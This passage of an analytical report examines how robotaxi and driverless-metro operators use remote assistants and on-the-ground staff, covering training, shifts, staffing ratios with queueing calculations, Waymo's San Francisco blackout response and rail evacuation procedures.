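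Beyond the licence, the companies look for different backgrounds. Tesla tries to hire people with experience of ride-hailing or other work in vehicles. May Mobility, a robotaxi developer in Michigan, requires experience of remote operations and strongly prefers a degree in a related field, according to DuPuis's letter to Markey (2026). Aurora has retrained some of its former commercial drivers, but requires the people who advise its lorries to have only a basic licence. None of the letters reports whether former drivers or engineers make fewer mistakes.

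The companies set their own safeguards against drug and alcohol use, and some are stricter than others. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months. If each selection is independent, an agent has about a 9% chance (0.55⁴) of going a year without a test. Tesla also tests at random, and Nuro tests regularly under a scheme modelled on federal transport rules. The only tests Interiano mentions at Aurora are for applicants and for staff whose manager has reasonable suspicion.

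Before each shift, May Mobility's staff report on a questionnaire whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they can work. The questionnaire helps only if an impaired employee answers honestly, so the manager's assessment is the more useful check.

### Training and retraining

Waymo's agents must pass a certification test for each type of request before they handle it live. Requests range from checking that a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Agents train through lectures, simulations based on recordings of real events, and supervised work on the live system. The software sends each request only to an agent certified for it, and agents cannot change their own permissions.

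A Waymo agent who has qualified only to check for litter cannot suggest a path past a double-parked van, even when everyone else is busy. The restriction is sensible, but in a surge like the one during the December power cut, it could leave some agents overloaded while others are idle. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks for the Event Response Team, its most senior agents, who all work in the United States.

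According to McNamara's letter, every agent must recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must complete remedial training before returning to live work. None of the other six letters gives a fixed interval for retraining.

Zoox provides more training when it changes its tools or extends the area its vehicles serve. At Tesla, team leads audit a random selection of help requests and take anyone found to have a gap in their knowledge off duty for coaching. When May Mobility finds a session that someone could have handled better, it turns the session into a training simulation and counsels the person involved. It dismisses people whose errors persist or are severe enough.

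Audits are good at finding mistakes in routine work. A regular retest can also show that someone has forgotten how to handle a rare request, if the test includes it.

Initial training is difficult to compare because only Wempe gives its full length, about 60 days at Motional. May Mobility starts with a several-day course and an assessment. Trainees then assist real vehicles under supervision, first away from public roads and later on them. The letters give neither pass rates nor error rates for qualified staff, so there is no way to tell which programme produces the best assistants.

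Internally, Waymo assesses agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time taken to resolve a request. Speed matters to passengers in a stopped car, but agents who know they are being timed may look less carefully at the camera images.

### Shifts and fatigue

Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days in one rotation and three in the next, for an average of 42 hours a week. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, in addition to lunch. Tesla's staff get two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break, and may work no more than five days in a row.

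Whether a 12-hour shift is too long depends partly on the workload, and none of the companies disclosed how often its vehicles send requests for help. An assistant who only answers requests can relax between them, unlike someone who monitors vehicles continuously. But a quiet night shift may also leave an assistant poorly prepared for a difficult request near the end.

Aurora trains its staff in managing fatigue, offers time off for it, and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports it. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. Both arrangements depend on people recognising when they are tired, and the research on newly woken pilots gives some reason to doubt that they will. Tesla also uses software that detects inattention, and May Mobility's managers look for signs of fatigue throughout the day.

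### What authority means in practice

#### An adviser whom the software can refuse

In most of the seven companies, the overseer can only advise, and the software can reject the advice. That advice can still considerably affect what the vehicle does. DuPuis wrote that May Mobility's staff may approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. If such a vehicle is waiting behind a double-parked van, the overseer cannot make it cross the centre line when its sensors detect an oncoming lorry, but without the overseer's approval it might not try to cross at all.

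The software does not always refuse bad advice. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

#### A remote driver of last resort

Tesla's remote staff also begin by advising. They can unlock the doors, restart the car's systems, change its destination, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. If all of this fails, they may drive the car.

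Steakley wrote that the overseers can take control only at 2 mph or less and then drive at no more than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, she wrote that the car must be stationary before they take direct control, which is slightly stricter. The automated system must grant access, and the connection and the vehicle must pass checks first. Tesla allows this so that they can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field staff.

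Once in control, the person must notice pedestrians without a prompt from the software. Tesla's training includes time behind the wheel, which suits this part of the job. The speed limit reduces the harm a mistake could do, but a car at 10 mph can still injure someone.

Waymo has a more limited tool for getting a stopped car off a high-speed road. A member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara does not count this as remote driving and wrote that nobody had used it outside training. It differs only slightly from remote driving, since a person decides that the car should move when the usual software has not moved it out of the lane.

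#### A controller who must explain the stop

The Office of Rail and Road wants whoever releases an unattended train after an obstacle to first record the cause and how it was resolved. It requires the same record when a door keeps failing to close or someone opens one without authority. If there is a fire in a station or tunnel ahead, an authorised person may let the train enter only after recording the suspected cause and confirming that the fire poses no risk to the train or its passengers.

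When a train has stopped between stations, the controller cannot restart it unless the train's own control system also confirms that it is in a safe condition to move. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, the operator must treat the train as failed and begin recovering it.

Neither the railway controller nor the robotaxi adviser can get a vehicle moving unless its automated system also permits it. The controller, unlike the adviser, must explain why the train stopped before authorising movement. Waymo logs every interaction, but its agents usually respond within seconds and do not have to establish that somebody has removed the cause of the stop. The railway's procedure keeps passengers waiting longer, but it suits a train, which cannot steer round an obstacle. It would be a poor choice for a car blocking an ambulance.

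Controllers may also drive a failed train remotely, at a limited speed and with a clear view of the track. The principles allow this only after the passengers have left the train. Steakley mentions no such condition for Tesla's cars.

### The dispute over assistants in the Philippines

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote agents worked in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey called this "completely unacceptable", according to NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*. Republican Representative Buddy Carter later asked the Transportation Department to investigate, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

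About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. The main argument from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey is that a licence is a minimum standard of competence and that road rules vary between countries. On this view, people who influence how cars behave on American roads should generally have passed an American test.

He also raised concerns about security and jobs. In a statement published by Capitol Releases (2026), he warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". His office added that foreign laws, rather than American rules, may govern cybersecurity and data protection at these centres.

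Waymo replied that these agents never drive the cars and do not handle the most complex tasks. McNamara wrote that the company continuously verifies their licences, requires good English and a clean driving record, and trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. Contractors' supervisors oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. The company also said it needs staff in several countries to run a round-the-clock service as it expands. Messages from the Philippines take about a tenth of a second longer, which matters less for advice than it would for steering.

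An American driving licence is only a rough test of the competence Markey is asking about. Drivers qualify in one state, but Waymo's agents in Michigan help cars in other states, and an ordinary driving test does not assess whether someone can judge a scene through a car's cameras. Markey's office also treats Motional's exceptions for disabled staff as very different from Waymo's policy, which suggests that the office accepts other evidence of competence in some cases.

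But Waymo has not supplied that evidence for its Philippine agents. It already measures correctness, so it could publish the error rates of American and Philippine agents on the same types of request. Similar rates would largely answer the objection about licences. A clear difference would support Markey, but would not show whether the licence was responsible.

The warning about "driver-like control" seems overstated for Waymo's design, because the Philippine agents can only make suggestions. An attacker who took over a centre could still send misleading answers to many cars at once, and the damage would depend on how many of those answers the software rejected. The objection about jobs does not depend on safety, so it would remain even if the Philippine agents made fewer mistakes than their American colleagues.

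### An industry standard and an audit against it

Waymo also says in its defence that an outside body has checked its programme. In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group run by SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, published a best practice for remote assistance. Interiano wrote that Aurora, a consortium member, led the work on the document's definitions and follows the best practice.

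The best practice, like SAE International's definitions, separates assistance from driving. Only the automated system determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. The best practice also gives guidance on training and on how assistants should respond to the event that prompted a request.

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme against the best practice. According to McNamara, the auditors spent several days at a remote assistance facility, watched training and daily operations, and considered whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. They found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

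The audit is better evidence than Waymo's own account because outsiders saw agents at work, which would make it harder for Waymo to describe a training programme that did not exist or to conceal routine remote driving. The finding about remote driving bears directly on Koopman's argument that Waymo's assistants are drivers in a real sense, but it does not settle that argument because the auditors applied the industry's definition of assistance, which Koopman disputes.

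An audit of this kind also cannot show that the standard is strict enough. Companies that employ remote assistants helped to write the standard. They know the work well, but they have an interest in requirements they can already meet. If a standard requires training but sets no maximum error rate, a company could comply fully while its assistants made too many mistakes. An auditor could measure the error rate by giving a sample of assistants recorded requests with known answers, including some that should be refused.

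### What Congress and the regulator have done

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants when he published his findings on 31 March 2026. He also promised a bill that would set standards for the assistants' location and qualifications, for communication delays and for reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

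A different bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote assistants, remote drivers and dispatchers for autonomous commercial vehicles to be in the United States or one of its territories, according to the text quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Remote assistants and drivers would also need a licence to operate a commercial vehicle, and some would be subject to federal limits on working hours, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*.

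Sidley thinks the location rule probably reflects concerns about staff abroad raised at a Senate hearing. Yet the bill would probably have little effect on Waymo's robotaxis, because it covers commercial vehicles such as lorries. It would affect Aurora more. Aurora's staff already work in the United States, but its basic licence requirement would no longer be enough, and its 12-hour shifts might have to change. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reported that the House transport committee had advanced the bill by the end of July 2026.

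NHTSA has so far moved towards guidance. On 30 July, it announced the first update of its automated-vehicle guidance since 2017 and opened a public docket on topics including remote assistance, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reported in November that the agency planned to discuss the guidance's status at a workshop on 1 and 2 December.

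NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for national performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) identifies the agency's partner as SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, which produced the best practice on remote assistance. Industry members will take part, so the question of who sets the standard could arise again if the project extends to remote staff.

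NHTSA already has some power over remote staff when a vehicle needs an exemption from federal design standards. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox's earlier exemption for demonstrations expressly allowed remote guidance and came with training and reporting requirements. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes an approach in which the agency can change the operating terms of a commercial exemption as the technology develops or safety problems arise. It could, for example, add a requirement for regular retraining. NHTSA cannot use this route to set conditions for remote staff at a company whose cars meet the design standards, because those cars need no exemption.

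## How many overseers a fleet needs

According to McNamara's letter to Senator Markey, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. An oversight ratio should count only vehicles in service, so Waymo's was presumably somewhat lower, since some of the fleet would have been charging or under repair.

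KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employs 70 remote operators. That understates the workforce, because keeping 70 operators on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or nearly 300 people at 40 hours each. The fleet has also grown. A recall in June covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). If Waymo still had 70 operators on duty, there would be about 57 vehicles for each.

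### Why the ratio does not measure safety

An assistant's workload depends on how often cars request help as well as on how many cars the assistant has. Suppose an assistant has 43 cars and takes 30 seconds to answer a request. If each car sends one request a day, the requests add up to about 22 minutes of work in 24 hours. If each of the same 43 cars sends a request every ten minutes, they add up to more than two hours of work every hour, which one person cannot do.

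An outsider therefore can't judge whether 70 assistants are enough without knowing how often the cars request help. All seven companies refused to give that figure to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Motional did say that help with unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but that is a share of interactions, so the total number could have risen or fallen.

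Waymo calls its request rate a trade secret. McNamara wrote that publishing it would show competitors how the company's engineering was progressing, how it planned to expand and how it ran customer service. He also argued that the raw number is irrelevant to judging the software, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so their figures could mislead.

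These are fair reasons not to rank companies by how often their cars request help, but weaker reasons to withhold the figures from a regulator, who could receive them in confidence along with the share of requests that needed an answer. Waymo evidently finds the rate useful, since it tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough agents.

Waymo's published figures set an upper limit on how much agent time the average trip takes. Its cars make about 400,000 trips a week, and having 70 agents on duty at all times provides 11,760 hours of work a week, so the limit is about 106 seconds per trip. The true figure must be lower, because agents who were busy every second could not respond promptly.

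### Fan-out and offered load

Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines that one person can handle. A simple formula estimates it:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The estimated number of machines one person can oversee is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. The added one is the machine the person is dealing with while the others run.

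If a robotaxi runs for two hours between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 241 (7,200 ÷ 30, plus one). If it runs for only five minutes and each answer takes a minute, the fan-out is 6. An assistant with 43 cars could easily handle them in the first case, but would have about seven times as many as they could handle in the second.

The formula overestimates the fan-out because it assumes that the cars' requests for help never overlap and that the assistant switches between cars instantly. The assistant must first work out where the car is and what its cameras show. If this adds 30 seconds to each request, the fan-out in the easy case falls from 241 to 121.

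For a whole control room, it is more convenient to calculate the offered load, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each takes to handle. Imagine that 3,000 vehicles each ask once every two hours and an answer takes 30 seconds:

1,500 requests an hour × 30 seconds = 12.5 hours of work every hour, or 12.5 busy assistants.

Thirteen assistants could do this work if requests arrived at regular intervals. But requests bunch together, so queues form at some times even though assistants are idle at others. The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, accounts for this. It uses the load and the number of staff to calculate how likely it is that all the assistants will be busy when a request arrives, and the average wait. The table applies the formula to the load of 12.5.

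| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 85% | 51 seconds |
| 14 | 59% | 12 seconds |
| 16 | 26% | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

A few spare assistants greatly reduce waiting, and with 70 almost no request would wait. Larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare assistants. If the fleet and its requests doubled, about 36 assistants, rather than 40, would keep waits as rare as 20 do here. On ordinary days, a growing company can therefore raise its oversight ratio without answering requests more slowly. A legal cap on the ratio would make it hire assistants who had little to do on those days.

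### When every vehicle asks at once

Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently, so one car's request about a fallen branch does not make a request from a car across town more likely. A power cut breaks this assumption because it causes the same problem for hundreds of cars.

If an outage makes each of 1,000 vehicles request help every five minutes, and each answer now takes 60 seconds, the vehicles send 12,000 requests an hour, enough to keep 200 assistants busy. Seventy assistants can answer only 4,200 an hour, so the backlog grows by 7,800 requests an hour.

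Cars that wait for an answer before moving would send no new requests while they waited, so the backlog would consist of stationary cars. If each car drove for five minutes after an answer and then stopped until it got another, about 350 of the 1,000 would be moving at any moment, 70 would be getting help from assistants, and 580 would be waiting, for more than eight minutes each time. Nearly two-thirds of the cars would be stationary, even though every assistant was working without a pause and no car had broken down.

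The request rates in both examples are invented, because the real ones are secret. The calculation also assumes that an assistant's sixtieth answer of the hour is no worse than the first, but none of the seven letters to Markey reports how accuracy changes as requests come faster. An auditor who tested assistants with recorded requests could measure this by sending the requests at increasing rates.

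### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company began having its cars request confirmation at dark traffic lights early in its deployment, as a precaution, and that this had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars drove without notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests from the cars rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

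According to the filing, these cars waited for an agent to deal with their requests, whereas McNamara says they normally resolve most requests on their own. That may be why 70 assistants are enough on an ordinary day, but at the dark intersections the cars stopped doing it just as the number of requests rose.

#### What the cars delayed

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the state's definition, the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. The Voice of San Francisco notes that some cars stopped more than once, although KQED and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both treated this figure as the number of cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, so it doesn't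 show how many were due to slow answers.

Waymo at first refused to reveal the number of stops. Its representative cited trade secrets at a hearing on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the figure three weeks later but still claimed that similar data was confidential. Without the duration and location of the stops, the city cannot tell which ones blocked an emergency route.

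*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes. In seven incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency believes its records miss many cases because staff were too busy to report them, but accepts that the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

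Emergency dispatchers then had to wait in a separate queue. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The 31 calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, including time on hold, which is about half of one person's time over the five hours. Two or three people reserved for these calls could probably have answered nearly all of them promptly, though they would have needed a way to get the cars moved.

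#### Was it a shortage of assistants?

Waymo's main explanation is the surge in requests, which fits the timing of many of the problems. But a Waymo car was already in the firefighters' way at the burning substation when the first crew arrived at 2:20 pm, well before the surge.

Poor connectivity may also have contributed to the delays. The outage knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said at the time that disrupted local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. Hiring more assistants would not have helped if they could not receive the cameras' pictures. Waymo's later filing attributes the slow answers to the volume of requests and does not mention connectivity.

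Extra assistants might also have struggled once the cars had jammed the streets. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. An assistant who sees one car at a time may tell it to go while another car is blocking it.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This seems the best description if management includes the decision to make cars wait for confirmation. The lights had been failing for five hours before the requests surged, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service.

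### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out. The cars there then have that information when they reach a dark light, and they send fewer requests.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company analyses demand and can increase the number of assistants to match. His colleague Sam Cooper said Waymo had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. According to SFCTA's summary, Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Jain's assurance is hard to accept without such figures, because the company was presumably already planning for demand in December.

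Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued that the outage showed a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). California's Department of Motor Vehicles updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026 (Assembly Transportation Committee, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies must now respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). When officials close an area electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

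A time limit is a better rule than a fixed ratio because it applies on the worst day as well as the average one, and each company can decide how to meet it. However, these limits protect the emergency services, and a promptly answered hotline helps a passenger whose car is waiting at a dark intersection only if someone calls about that car.

San Francisco asked the Public Utilities Commission to go further and require companies to have emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to test those plans jointly with the city. Waymo did not think the outage raised any safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. The city has the better argument because, although a bigger fleet handles routine requests more efficiently, in an outage it puts more cars in front of traffic lights that aren't working.

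The next large test came on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and others blocked key streets, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Mayor Lurie asked the state for standards that cover extraordinary conditions as well as typical ones. Crowds and traffic caused the problem this time, so marking a region as blacked out would not have prevented it. It is not clear from his account whether the cars were also waiting for assistants.

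### Four ways to survive a surge

In the hypothetical outage, 1,000 cars produced enough work for 200 assistants, but only 70 were on duty. The company could close this gap by reducing the number of requests, adding assistants or taking cars out of service. It could also design the cars to manage when no assistant responds.

#### Fewer requests

Seventy assistants could just keep up if each car requested help about once every 14 minutes instead of every five. With Waymo's regional marking, a person or system establishes once that the power is out, and hundreds of cars no longer need to send separate requests about it. Reducing requests this way is probably the cheapest remedy, and it takes effect faster than calling in staff.

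The drawback is that nobody checks the cars' judgement at each intersection. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic at some intersections, according to the company's account, and treating the lights there as a four-way stop would be wrong. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of problems at manually controlled intersections. A company should therefore cut requests about situations its software handles reliably and keep those about police officers, even if both come from the same intersection.

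#### Reserve staff

The company would need at least 130 more assistants, plus some spare capacity to keep the queue short. They would have to be qualified to handle the type of request involved and able to start within minutes. After half an hour, the original 70 alone would be 3,900 requests behind.

Waymo can transfer work between its centres if one fails, but this does not add capacity when all of them are answering the same surge. Moving assistants to San Francisco's requests could also slow answers to cars in other cities. Reserve staff make more sense if they have other useful work they can drop, such as reviewing recorded sessions.

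#### A smaller active fleet

Seventy assistants could support at most 350 cars at the outage's request rate. Nalevanko wrote that Zoox tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are, and that if necessary it will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move sessions to another centre. Reducing the number of cars is sensible when no more staff are available.

Suspending service is hard to time because a car that stops taking passengers still has to get off the road, perhaps through the same dark intersections. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo said it had not cancelled trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is understandable, but it means the company must start withdrawing cars while the assistants can still keep up, and accept that it will sometimes lose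 an evening's fares to a withdrawal that proves unnecessary.

#### Stopping safely without an answer

Interiano wrote that Aurora's lorries must remain safe even if no assistant ever responds, by carrying out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is the only one of the four remedies that works when the phone network is down.

Pulling over suits one lorry with a hard shoulder beside it better than hundreds of taxis in a city centre. Each car that pulls over takes a space the next one might need, and a car that finds no space may stop in the lane. Sam Gebler, who leads the local firefighters' union, told KQED that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and if the first one cannot determine what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Stopping may protect the people inside but block an ambulance behind them. It also moves work from the control room to the street, because someone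 has to fetch a car that cannot continue by itself.

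## Staff on the ground when a vehicle stops

A vehicle that has stopped safely can still leave people in danger, such as passengers in a smoky metro carriage or a patient waiting for an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi. Somebody may have to go to the vehicle, and the outcome depends partly on how soon they arrive.

### A stalled train, step by step

Suppose a passenger on an unattended metro train smells smoke between two stations and presses the alarm. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles for GoA4, the controller immediately gets an alert and the relevant camera pictures, then directs the train to stop at the next suitable point or station, where the emergency services can reach it. This makes a train that can still move less likely to strand its passengers in a tunnel. If any part of the train is still at a platform when the alarm goes off, the train stops immediately.

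If the power fails before the train gets there, the controller still has to keep talking to the passengers, so the voice link to every carriage must work without the normal supply. The operator works out how long its worst foreseeable incident would take, and the link must last at least that long. If emptying every stalled train could take two hours, a battery that runs the link for one hour is not enough. The train also checks the link automatically and reports a safety-critical fault if it fails in any carriage.

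The controller then follows a plan that the train operator and track owner have agreed in advance. The train may be able to "limp home", which avoids an evacuation. Otherwise, staff must make the train and track safe to approach by stopping other trains and usually cutting the traction power.

Passengers then leave by the doors on the less dangerous side, but only once the train cannot start again by itself. Staff lead them to a station, another train or another safe place within the times set in the plan.

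Recovery of the empty train comes last, and the operator can choose between three methods:

- A qualified person boards the train and drives it slowly from a console with a view of the track ahead.
- A remote driver in the control room does the same, using cameras.
- A rescue train moves it, and the rescue driver relies on cameras or on an assistant at the front of the failed train.

Only remote driving avoids sending someone to the train, and it requires a working connection and a train that still has power. If either is lost, the operator will need staff at the trackside, even if it has invested heavily in remote control.

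Passengers can disrupt this sequence by leaving early. If someone forces a door open, the train must make an emergency stop, controllers must be able to halt other trains approaching the spot, and the electrical supply must be discharged. No train may continue in unattended mode where controllers know someone is on the track. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that one passenger leaving early can strand people on several other trains, and they may then try to get out too.

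### What "at least as effective" requires

The Office of Rail and Road says the evacuation plan must be "at least as effective in retaining control and ensuring prompt evacuation" as staff on board. The operator must meet both requirements, and promptness is easier to calculate than control.

If it takes 12 minutes to stop the other trains and cut the power, even an attendant on board could not lead passengers onto the track sooner. Evacuation of an unattended train can start just as soon if a team from the nearest station arrives within those 12 minutes. If the team takes 20 minutes, evacuation starts eight minutes later than it would with an attendant.

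The delay from relying on teams instead of onboard attendants gets much longer when several trains stop together. Suppose that a power failure strands ten trains, the operator has four teams, and each team needs 30 minutes to empty a train and reach the next one. The first four evacuations begin after 20 minutes, the next four after 50, and the last two after 80. With an attendant on every train, all ten could have begun after 12. A rehearsal with a single broken-down train would show the operator that its plan was eight minutes slower than the standard, but not that some passengers might wait an extra 68 minutes.

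These timings are invented, but a shared team, such as a pool of remote assistants, falls behind when every vehicle needs help at once, whereas attendants are already spread across the trains.

Retaining control is harder to measure. An attendant can see someone reaching for the emergency handle and explain, face to face, why it is a bad idea. A controller can make announcements and answer calls, but may have to do so for ten trains. The principles do not include a method for comparing the two. An operator could record how often passengers open the doors during stoppages of similar length on attended and unattended lines. UITP, the international association of public transport, has already collected its members' lessons from what it calls spontaneous evacuations, in which passengers leave without help from staff.

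#### Passengers who did not wait in Vancouver

Vancouver's SkyTrain, which runs mostly on elevated track, normally has no staff on its trains. On 17 and 21 July 2014, two separate failures stopped trains across much of the network. The second began when an electrician working at the operations centre tripped a circuit breaker. Staff had to travel to the stalled trains to restart them by hand or help people off. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the track.

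Once people were on the track, staff had to keep the power off and make sure the line was clear before trains could run. The passengers who walked probably got out sooner, at some risk to themselves, while those who stayed on board waited longer.

TransLink, the regional transport authority, commissioned an independent review from Gary McNeil, a former head of GO Transit in the Toronto area. He made 20 recommendations, including making the equipment less vulnerable to a single failure, getting staff to stalled trains faster and improving announcements to passengers.

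Someone in a hot, crowded carriage who can see a station a short way along the track, and has no idea when help will come, has an understandable reason to leave, so the walkouts should not be blamed on reckless passengers. An evacuation plan that works only if everyone stays on board for an hour is a poor one. Attendants on every train would probably have kept more people on board, but this is unproven because no comparable staffed trains stalled in the same incidents.

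#### Seven seconds in Yokohama

An attendant is less clearly useful when an accident happens quickly. On 1 June 2019, an unattended train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction from the Shin-Sugita terminus. It hit the buffers after about 25 metres, injuring more than a dozen passengers. The Japan Transport Safety Board traced the accident to a broken wire, which stopped the signal to change direction from reaching the motor controls, so the motors kept driving the train the way it had been going.

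An attendant would have had five seconds to notice, decide and brake, assuming that the train accelerated at one metre per second squared and that its emergency brakes could slow it at the same rate. Without braking, the train would have covered the 25 metres to the buffers in about seven seconds. If somebody applied the brakes after *t* seconds, the train would have travelled *t*²/2 metres by then and would need another *t*²/2 to stop. The total is *t*² metres, which reaches 25 when *t* is five.

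A driver with a hand on the controls might have stopped the train, since a train moving backwards is easy to notice. An attendant halfway down the train, helping someone with a pushchair, probably wouldn't have reached the emergency control in time. Either could have looked after the injured straight away. Drivers returned to the line for about three months after the accident, but automatic equipment that brakes as soon as a train moves the wrong way seems a better long-term remedy, because it doesn't depend on someone reaching the controls.

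### Attendants on trains that can run without them

The grade of automation is not a reliable guide to whether a train has staff on board. Researchers at the Railway and Transport Strategy Centre at Imperial College London found that some metros with lines capable of GoA4 have attendants on all their trains, an arrangement they called "Attended GoA4", according to a summary by the Community of Metros. The formal definitions are based on the assumption that anyone on board is needed to run the train, but these metros use attendants for other reasons, such as customer service.

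London's Docklands Light Railway is different because its attendants close the doors. The Office of Rail and Road says the line could technically run unattended, but the way the doors work would have to change. An Attended GoA4 train runs the same without its attendant unless it stalls.

When a vehicle stops, a customer-service attendant's usefulness depends on training. An attendant who knows the evacuation plan can calm passengers and prepare them to leave while the controller has the power cut. One who is also qualified to use the driving console could move the empty train without waiting for a colleague. An attendant trained only to answer ticket questions might do little more than pass on announcements, though even that could keep some people off the track.

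Keeping an attendant on every train all day is expensive when breakdowns are rare. The expense is easier to justify if the attendant helps passengers on the other days, and response teams, the alternative, also cost money while they spend most of their time waiting. The Imperial researchers compared metros by their total operating staff relative to the number of stations and trains in service. That is a fairer basis for the decision than counting only the staff on trains, because a line that removes its attendants may need more staff at stations.

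### When first responders have to move the robotaxi

Robotaxi passengers can usually get out and walk to the pavement. The vehicle remains in the road, and police officers and firefighters often end up moving it.

After a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a Waymo car got in the way of an ambulance. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) reports that a police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach the company's specialists, then took nearly a minute, in communication with Waymo, to disengage the automated system and drive the car into a nearby garage. The ambulance found another route, and officials said the delay had no serious consequences. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes.

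The recovery took three minutes, which is quick by most standards, but it occupied a police officer who could have been doing other work at the scene of a shooting. The officer could drive the vehicle away only because it had a steering wheel, which Zoox vehicles and the Tesla Cybercab lack.

A case in California took much longer. In August 2025, an automated vehicle was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*. The office was promoting the senator's bill and is not always careful with figures. For example, it says the San Francisco power cut stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles, but that is close to the number of stops and nearly twice the number of vehicles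 involved.

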